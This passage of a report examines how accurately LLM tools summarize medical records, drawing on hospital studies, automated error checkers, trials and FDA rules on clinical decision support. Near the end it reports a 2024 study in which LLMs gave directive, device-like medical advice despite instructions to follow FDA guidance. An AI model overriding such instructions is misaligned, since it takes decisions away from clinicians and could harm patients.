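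The true share may be lower, since few people like to report skipping a safety check. The reported share is also much higher than the roughly 30% of questions for which physicians in the heart failure study opened the EHR. But the two figures measure different things. A clinician who signs a letter is responsible for every line of it, while a physician reading a summary may need only a few facts.

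Users who trusted AI more checked less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). This matters because trust tends to grow as a tool improves. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write notes from recorded consultations, reports that participants in a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator described a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check a product less as it proves reliable.

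### How many errors remain after checking

A simple formula shows how these behaviors combine. Suppose a set of summaries contains $N$ claims and a share $e$ of them is wrong. Readers check a share $c$ of the claims against the source, and when they check a wrong claim, they notice the error with probability $d$. The number of errors that remain is

$$R = N \times e \times (1 - c \times d)$$

At an error rate of 3%, which is close to the rate found in the manual check of Scout, 100 summaries with 40 claims each would contain 120 errors among 4,000 claims. The table uses checking and detection rates from the studies above. Those rates come from different readers and tasks, so the results are illustrations and not forecasts.

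| Share of claims checked | Errors noticed when checked | Errors left, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 120 |
| 30%, as in the heart failure study | 70%, as with phrase links | 95 |
| 70%, as in the Romanian survey | 12.5%, as without links | 110 |
| 70% | 56%, as in *CARE* | 73 |
| 70% | 70% | 61 |
| 100% | 70% | 36 |

Better links mainly raise $d$, and they may also raise $c$ by making checks quicker. But links are of limited use if few readers open them. With 30% of claims checked, even perfect detection would leave 84 errors. Checking also achieves little if readers miss the problem in the source, as the third row shows.

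Making the summaries more accurate helps every reader, including those who never check. Halving the error rate to 1.5% would leave 60 errors even if nobody checked, about as many as in the fifth row. But some of that benefit could disappear if readers checked less. Suppose a better model cut the error rate from 3% to 2%, and readers responded by checking 30% of claims instead of 70%. If they still caught 70% of the errors in the claims they checked, 63 errors would remain, compared with 61 before the improvement.

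The formula assumes that readers are as likely to check a wrong claim as a correct one. The clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect interface said they would check whatever was important or surprising. They would then catch more errors than the formula predicts if the errors look odd, and fewer if they look plausible, like the false symptoms Flan-T5 generated that matched a radiologist's query. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date for a routine visit.

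The formula does not include omissions. Partly because generated summaries can omit information, Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to use them as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart.

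## Ratings and error counts for generated summaries in hospitals

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary so that the next doctor knows what happened. The narrative part rewrites earlier notes, and several hospitals have tested whether an LLM can draft it. These tests compare the LLM's rewriting with a doctor's, so they can't show whether the next doctor would do better with quotations. They do report how many errors appear in generated text that covers a whole hospital stay.

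### Similar ratings, more errors

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a narrative for each stay, and 22 senior physicians compared it with the physician's original without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them were hospitalists (physicians who treat only inpatients). The others worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where doctors receive such summaries. Two hospitalists also checked each pair of narratives for errors against all the notes written before discharge.

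| | LLM | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of an average error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
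| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The differences in overall quality and hallucinations could easily be due to chance. Some of the statements counted as hallucinations in the physicians' summaries may also have been true, since Ando and colleagues found that doctors put things in discharge summaries that appear nowhere in the notes.

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the LLM's extra errors, which fits its scores for concision and comprehensiveness. The LLM's errors were no more harmful on average than the physicians', but there were more of them, which probably explains why reviewers rated its narratives as more harmful overall. Both overall harm ratings were below 1, the level for emotional distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors, six by the LLM and five by physicians, scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm. Ten of the 11 were omissions.

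These were fairly easy cases because the researchers left out any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, about a third the length of the median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now.

A London study of a small model, GPT-4o mini, had a very different result. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that reviewers compared 645 generated and 649 clinician-written summaries from five sites with the full records. They gave a potential-harm score of 3 or more to 26.2% of the generated summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. Clinicians were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to sign off on the generated summaries with minor or no edits.

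A stronger model can't be the reason. The London team designed its prompt with clinicians, which may have helped. The London doctors' own summaries also seem to have been much worse than those in San Francisco, though the harm scores may not be on the same scale. Ratings relative to doctors depend on how well those doctors write summaries, so a hospital cannot assume that either result will hold for its own staff.

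In a third comparison, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. This again favors the LLM, although some edits may have changed only the style.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

Drafting a discharge summary is a fixed task that a hospital can test in advance, but Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask for any summary they like. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team built ChatEHR after an earlier tool proved inconvenient because users had to copy and paste from the record.

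ChatEHR opens in a tab inside the EHR. The user chooses a time range and the types of data to include, such as notes, laboratory results or records from other hospitals. The software then assembles the record and gives it to an LLM with the user's question. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the answers. It can handle up to 20 million tokens this way, and most answers arrive within 20 seconds.

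The instructions tell the LLM to use only facts from the patient's notes and to keep medical terms as they appear there. A training video told users to verify the output, but the answers had no links to the notes. Shah and colleagues plan to add a citation for each fact.

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In roughly three months, 1,075 people completed the training and the tool ran 23,000 sessions, with about 100 users on a typical day. The paper calls all 1,075 "routine users", although only about 729 had used it in more than one week. Diagnostic radiology was among the heaviest users, which suggests that the need Ahsan and colleagues identified is real. About 30% of queries were requests for a summary, and another 28% were searches for something in the record, such as recent chemotherapy.

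The paper estimates that the chat tool saves time worth $2.2 million a year. This assumes that each query saves ten minutes, which nobody measured.

### How software counted the errors

Clinicians cannot check thousands of summaries by hand, so Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact, an automated checker that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) developed at Stanford. VeriFact splits a summary into short statements and retrieves related facts from the patient's record for each one. An LLM then decides whether those facts support the statement. For example, VeriFact might split "She bled from a duodenal ulcer in 2021 while taking naproxen" into statements about the ulcer, the year and the drug, and could then accept two of them and reject the other.

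VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Even this level of agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable error count, because most statements in a summary are supported. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 statements are unsupported and a checker misjudges 7% of both supported and unsupported statements. It would catch 28 of the 30 but also flag 68 supported ones, so about seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Duke's researchers had this problem with Scout. When they reviewed some of the claims that an automated judge had flagged as errors, they found support in the chart for most of them.

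ChatEHR's version of the checker is coarser than the original:

1. It cuts the summary and the record into pieces of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
2. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar embeddings.
3. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether these support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. If they don't, it explains why in one or two sentences.
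4. A second prompt sorts the problems in those explanations into hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the record, and inaccuracies, which conflict with it.

(In the broader sense of the word, both are hallucinations.)

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
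| Summaries with no more than one error of either kind | 44% | 50% |

After launch, summaries averaged 2.33 errors each, but the errors were concentrated in some of the summaries. If they had been scattered at random, only about 32% of summaries would have had one or none. In a manual review of the pilot, the common errors were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, and actions credited to the wrong person. The LLM also sometimes misinterpreted the purpose of the care, for example by interpreting tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

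The true number of errors could be higher or lower. The checker may label a true statement a hallucination because it failed to retrieve the right passage. It is also instructed to reject anything that follows only with outside medical knowledge, so "Naproxen probably caused the ulcer" would count as an error, although Ando and colleagues would have allowed it. An error in the overlap between two pieces could count twice. The checker could also undercount errors, because a two-sentence explanation may not list every error in a piece and the checker does not check for omissions. Shah and colleagues do not report how often their version agreed with clinicians, and VeriFact's 92.7% does not apply to a checker that works differently.

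After launch, Stanford monitored the tool by applying this count to a 10% sample of conversations and collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only about 5% of users gave ratings, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. Shah and colleagues expect users to check less as they get used to the tool and recommend tracking how often they open the source documents.

### Errors per summary, per sentence and per claim

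ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary may sound far worse than Scout's 3.2% of claims, but the two figures have different units. Let $e$ be the share of claims that are wrong and $n$ the number of claims in a summary. The average number of errors per summary is $n \times e$. If errors occur independently, the share of summaries with at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Scout's hand-checked outputs averaged 37.4 claims. The table assumes that ChatEHR's summaries were equally long and that each sentence makes two claims:

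| Unit | Scout | ChatEHR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Sentences with an error | 6.3% | 12% |
| Errors per summary | 1.2 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with an error | 70% | 91% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the same tool as wrong in 3% of its claims or in 70% of its outputs.

The comparison between the two tools depends heavily on the assumed summary length. If ChatEHR's summaries averaged 80 claims, only 2.9% would be wrong, slightly less than Scout's share. The 91% figure is also probably too high, because the formula assumes that errors were not concentrated in some summaries, and ChatEHR's were. In addition, people counted Scout's few errors, while software counted ChatEHR's.

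Even with the same unit, studies may sort errors differently. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports the share of summaries with each type of error for 100 emergency visits, also at San Francisco. With GPT-4, 42% contained a hallucination, 10% an inaccuracy and 47% an omission. The discharge study's averages can be converted to this unit by assuming that errors were scattered at random, in which case an average of $m$ errors per summary means that a share $1-e^{-m}$ has at least one (here $e$ is the constant 2.718):

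| | Emergency summaries | Discharge narratives (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| With a hallucination | 42% | 21% |
| With an inaccuracy | 10% | 61% |
| With either | 42% to 52% | 69% |

The reviewers probably distinguished hallucinations from inaccuracies differently, since it would be odd for two versions of GPT-4 to differ this much in opposite directions. The combined figures are therefore the safer comparison, although they still come from different kinds of notes.

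### Stanford's discharge drafts

An error rate also depends on who is looking for errors and why. For ten weeks in 2025, another Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted hospital summaries every night for 11 hospitalists. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the LLM wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, revised it using the notes in date order, cross-checked it and added citations. In tests with several models, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that this procedure consistently kept more important facts than a single prompt did, but cost more.

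The hospitalists received the drafts by email and could choose whether to use them. They used some of the generated text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis, and leaving out those doubts makes a diagnosis look more certain than it does in the notes.

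The hospitalists judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm even if nobody edited them. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators reviewed it and concluded that it posed no risk.

These ratings probably overstate the tool's quality, because physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not. They may have ignored the worst drafts without comment. Suppose three of the 12 drafts with some potential for harm were among the 12 unused drafts that received feedback. Weighting used and unused drafts by their actual numbers would then raise the share with potential for harm from 12% to about 17%.

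The 2% hallucination rate doesn't prove that MedAgentBrief was more faithful than the San Francisco drafts. MedAgentBrief used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its raters were busy treating patients, while the San Francisco reviewers were assigned to look for errors.

For the seven physicians with earlier data, the median time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians believed they had saved more, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is more than the computer logs recorded for a whole summary before the pilot. The logs may not include time spent reading notes, since Stanford University (2026) says a summary usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to write. Even so, a saving of over 15 minutes would be at least half of that time.

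Average work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although two of the ten physicians who answered both surveys reported more exhaustion. The pilot had no comparison group, so the drop could have had another cause, such as a quieter ward.

### A randomized trial in outpatient clinics

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomized 284 outpatient clinicians to work as usual or with a summary tool from Epic, a leading supplier of EHR software. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* notes that the participants knew which group they were in.

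The tool reads at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026). At six characters per word, the character limit is about 4,000 words, or 7% of the median emergency chart in 2022. A clinician can choose which notes to include, but the summary omits anything found only in the others.

Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) gives the results after 90 days:

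| Outcome | Result with the tool |
|---|---|
| Mental and physical effort of preparing for visits (0–400) | 27.4 points lower |
| Work exhaustion (4-point scale) | 0.24 points lower |
| Time per encounter | 1.2 seconds shorter |
| Summaries that clinicians interacted with | 14.2% of 74,474 |
| The same share in the first and third months | 21.5% and 10.5% |
| Users with concerns about accuracy or the tool's limitations | 57.1% |

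Exhaustion fell less than half as much as it did in the MedAgentBrief pilot. The tools did different jobs, but one would also expect a smaller effect once a comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway.

The time saving is an average over all encounters, including the many in which clinicians did not interact with the summary. Even if the whole saving came from the 14.2% in which they did, it was only about eight seconds per encounter.

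Yesil Science blames distrust, arguing that clinicians who suspect errors have to double-check everything. That may be right, but the 57.1% figure combines worries about accuracy with complaints about the tool's limitations. Some clinicians may have stopped using the summaries because the tool covered too few notes or because they already knew their patients.

The fall in exhaustion is harder to explain because the roughly 142 clinicians in the group interacted with an average of about 74 summaries each in 90 days, fewer than one a day. They may have read others without clicking on them. Exhaustion was self-reported, so some clinicians may have reported feeling better because they expected a new tool to help.

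## The US rule that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, how a tool presents its evidence can affect whether it is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software for diagnosis and treatment, and may require clearance or approval before a developer can sell one. Congress exempted some decision-support software, and one condition of the exemption is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

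The exemption is in section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act (U.S. Congress, *114th Congress Public Law 255*), which became law in December 2016. While the bill was before Congress, Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* quoted a supporter who reasoned that if a physician can double-check the basis for a recommendation, the software only supports the physician and doesn't need regulation.

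### Four conditions

Suppose a tool reads the record of the woman in the invented case, along with a guideline, and recommends the blood thinner apixaban. It is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

| Condition | What it means for this tool |
|---|---|
| It is not intended to analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitoring device | It can read a report of an irregular heartbeat, but not the heart tracing itself |
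| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Notes and guidelines both count |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | "Consider apixaban" can qualify, but a version for the patient can't |
| It enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the intent is not for the professional to rely primarily on it | The physician can find out why the tool suggests apixaban for this patient |

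The health secretary can withdraw the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, after publishing the evidence and allowing at least 30 days for comment. The secretary must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the software's information or recommendation.

A separate exemption covers EHR functions that display the equivalent of a paper chart without interpreting it for diagnosis or treatment. This could include software that opens a whole note. Software that selects sentences because they bear on a diagnosis would probably have to meet the four conditions instead, even if it copies every word exactly.

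### What FDA expects clinicians to see

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, is the guidance in force. It is not binding, and developers can use another approach that satisfies the statute. To help developers meet the review condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state who the intended users and patients are, what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.

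FDA also wants a plain-language summary of how the software makes its recommendations, for example by using an expert panel or a statistical model. Clinicians should be able to see how that logic applied to the patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient meets. They should also have access to the sources, including the date or version of any guideline.

To understand the software's limits, clinicians should also be able to learn what data the developers used, how the software performed in validation studies, and whether those results are likely to hold for their own patients. The output should flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. To avoid overloading the reader, FDA suggests putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. A short summary with links can do this.

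Two of FDA's hypothetical examples show how disclosure affects whether a tool qualifies. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a particular patient. The cancer tool qualifies because it identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool does not qualify because clinicians can't get the full reports and the software does not identify the best matches.

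Evidence of accuracy cannot replace this information. In another example, developers trained a tool for mammogram follow-up on 100,000 cases and gave clinicians a summary of its performance. The tool still does not meet the rule, partly because clinicians cannot see which details from the record it used or which ones most influenced the recommendation.

### Urgent decisions

FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it cites its evidence well.

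The guidance does not define "time-critical", and its examples leave many cases unclear. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device. FDA also counts software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily measurements as supporting time-critical decisions. But software that suggests options for intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests can qualify as non-device software. The apixaban tool might qualify if it were meant for long-term stroke prevention, even in an emergency department, but probably not if it were meant to guide emergency treatment.

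### What changed from 2022

Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 version, which allows a direct comparison:

| Topic | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the condition on recommendations | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions |
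| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the condition on recommendations | No blanket exclusion, and FDA lists some scores it does not intend to regulate |
| Explanation of the software's logic | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and review | FDA's explanation now rests mainly on the review condition |

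The risk estimates that McInerney and colleagues' tool displayed would have failed in 2022. They might be acceptable now for a decision that can wait, but that case is hard to make in intensive care.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA can withdraw its leniency toward single recommendations, because it still holds that they fail the condition. The 2022 text already excluded time-sensitive tasks under the review condition, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes urgency as a new element of it. FDA made most of the changes in the version issued on January 6, 2026. The January 29 version deleted leftover references to urgency from the discussion of recommendations.

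### Three displays of the same recommendation

Suppose the apixaban tool relies on this invented guideline sentence: "Consider apixaban in patients over 65 with atrial fibrillation if any past bleeding has resolved." (Atrial fibrillation is the woman's type of irregular heartbeat.) The tool recommends "Consider apixaban" and could support that in any of these ways:

- **Quotes alone:** the guideline sentence and "Rpt EGD 2022 healed", each with its source and date.
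- **Rewritten, no source:** "She is over 65 and has atrial fibrillation, and the ulcer that bled in 2021 had healed by 2022, so she meets the guideline's criteria."
- **Rewritten, with linked quotes:** the same sentence, with each part linked to a supporting quote that opens in the full note or guideline.

FDA's guidance does not discuss these displays, so the comparison below is analysis, not a legal finding.

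| What FDA expects | Quotes alone | Rewritten, no source | Rewritten, with linked quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that the clinician can identify and open | Yes, if the full documents are available | No | Yes |
| Information the clinician can understand | Partly, because the note is in shorthand | Yes | Yes |
| How the patient matches the guideline | The clinician has to work it out | Stated, but hard to check | Stated and easy to check |
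| Missing or unexpected patient data | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| How developers built and tested the tool | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The rewritten version without a source has the weakest case for meeting the rule. Its developer could argue that the physician already has access to the record and the guideline, but the physician would not know which guideline the tool used or which of several hundred notes mentions the healed ulcer. Quotes alone solve that problem, but the physician still has to work out how they fit together, so a short explanation of how the patient meets each criterion would help.

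The version with linked quotes has the strongest case for qualifying under the rule, but only if the quotes support the whole explanation, and they often don't. All three versions would also need more information about the patient's missing data and how the tool was developed. None would qualify if the tool were meant for urgent decisions.

### Exact quotation is not a requirement

Neither the statute nor the guidance requires a tool to quote its evidence exactly. FDA asks for several explanations in plain language, and its cancer example includes brief summaries of studies. A tool could therefore rewrite all its evidence and still meet the review condition if clinicians could identify and open the sources.

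Even an exact quote can fall short of FDA's expectation that recommendations rest on information that omits nothing material, because the quote can leave out an exception. The depression example also suggests that an isolated quote is a poor substitute for access to the full document.

### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The statute concerns what software is intended to enable, so a tool could qualify even if most clinicians never opened a source. Verma and colleagues found that physicians may rely on a summary alone for most questions, even when it has references.

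The condition also says the developer must not intend clinicians to rely primarily on the recommendation, but clinicians may not use the product as intended. FDA considers how automated the software is and says developers may need to do usability tests. It does not set a minimum share of recommendations that clinicians must check. A usability test could show that clinicians can find and understand the evidence when asked, but they might still skip it on a busy shift.

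An earlier FDA draft was stricter and more explicit about the ability to review. According to the 2018 paper *Genetic database software as medical devices*, the draft called for users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, without relying primarily on the software. It did not require them to do so each time.

### FDA's reasons and developers' objections

FDA's main concern is automation bias, where clinicians may follow incorrect advice from the software or fail to act because it did not prompt them. FDA warns that urgency makes this worse because clinicians have less time to consider other information.

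Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that FDA supports this reasoning with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. There is better evidence for automation bias in medicine, such as the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced mammogram readers. But that experiment did not test whether urgency increases the bias, which FDA needs to show to justify its treatment of urgent decisions.

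Developers and their lawyers also argue that FDA has added conditions that Congress did not write. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) calls part of FDA's interpretation narrower than Congress intended. Covington reports similar criticism, including from the chairman of the Senate health committee. It also notes that the statute does not list urgency among its conditions.

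FDA's reply is partly sensible, because clinicians cannot review evidence they have no time to read. But the radiologists in Ahsan and colleagues' study could check copied sentences quickly, so a well-chosen quote might leave time for review in some urgent cases. The guidance has no exception for such cases.

Disclosure is another point of dispute. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the 2022 expectations as "virtually impossible to meet" and say developers struggled to explain their software without revealing trade secrets. They welcome the shorter explanations that FDA now accepts, but they question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them.

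### Can anyone review the basis of an LLM's answer?

Some researchers doubt that an LLM can satisfy the review condition at all. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the real basis of an LLM's answer is a series of probability calculations that a clinician cannot usefully inspect. Any explanation the LLM gives is also generated text and may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. The paper also warns that an LLM can invent citations or cite real sources that do not support the claim.

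How serious this objection is depends on whether "basis" means the medical evidence for the recommendation or the LLM's internal calculations. A physician can judge the guideline and the note without knowing how the LLM found them, but linked quotes do not reveal the calculations. In its guidance, FDA expects both evidence and a general account of the software's logic. The mammogram example is a problem for LLMs because FDA wanted clinicians to know which variables had influenced the recommendation. Quotes can show that evidence supports an answer, but not that the LLM relied on that evidence or considered contrary evidence.

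LLMs can also give directives instead of recommendations. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular LLMs readily gave device-like advice despite instructions to follow FDA's guidance. Those models are now old, but citations would not prevent the same problem in a newer one. A chatbot could cite a clinical guideline accurately and still turn "consider apixaban" into an order to start it.

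The 2026 guidance mentions AI only in passing and does not explain how a generative tool could meet the conditions. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper raises the questions of whether a chatbot could become more directive as a conversation goes on and whether the user knows enough to evaluate an answer independently. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until October 19 and states that the paper does not change policy.

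According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This does not show that the generative tools already in hospitals meet the four conditions.
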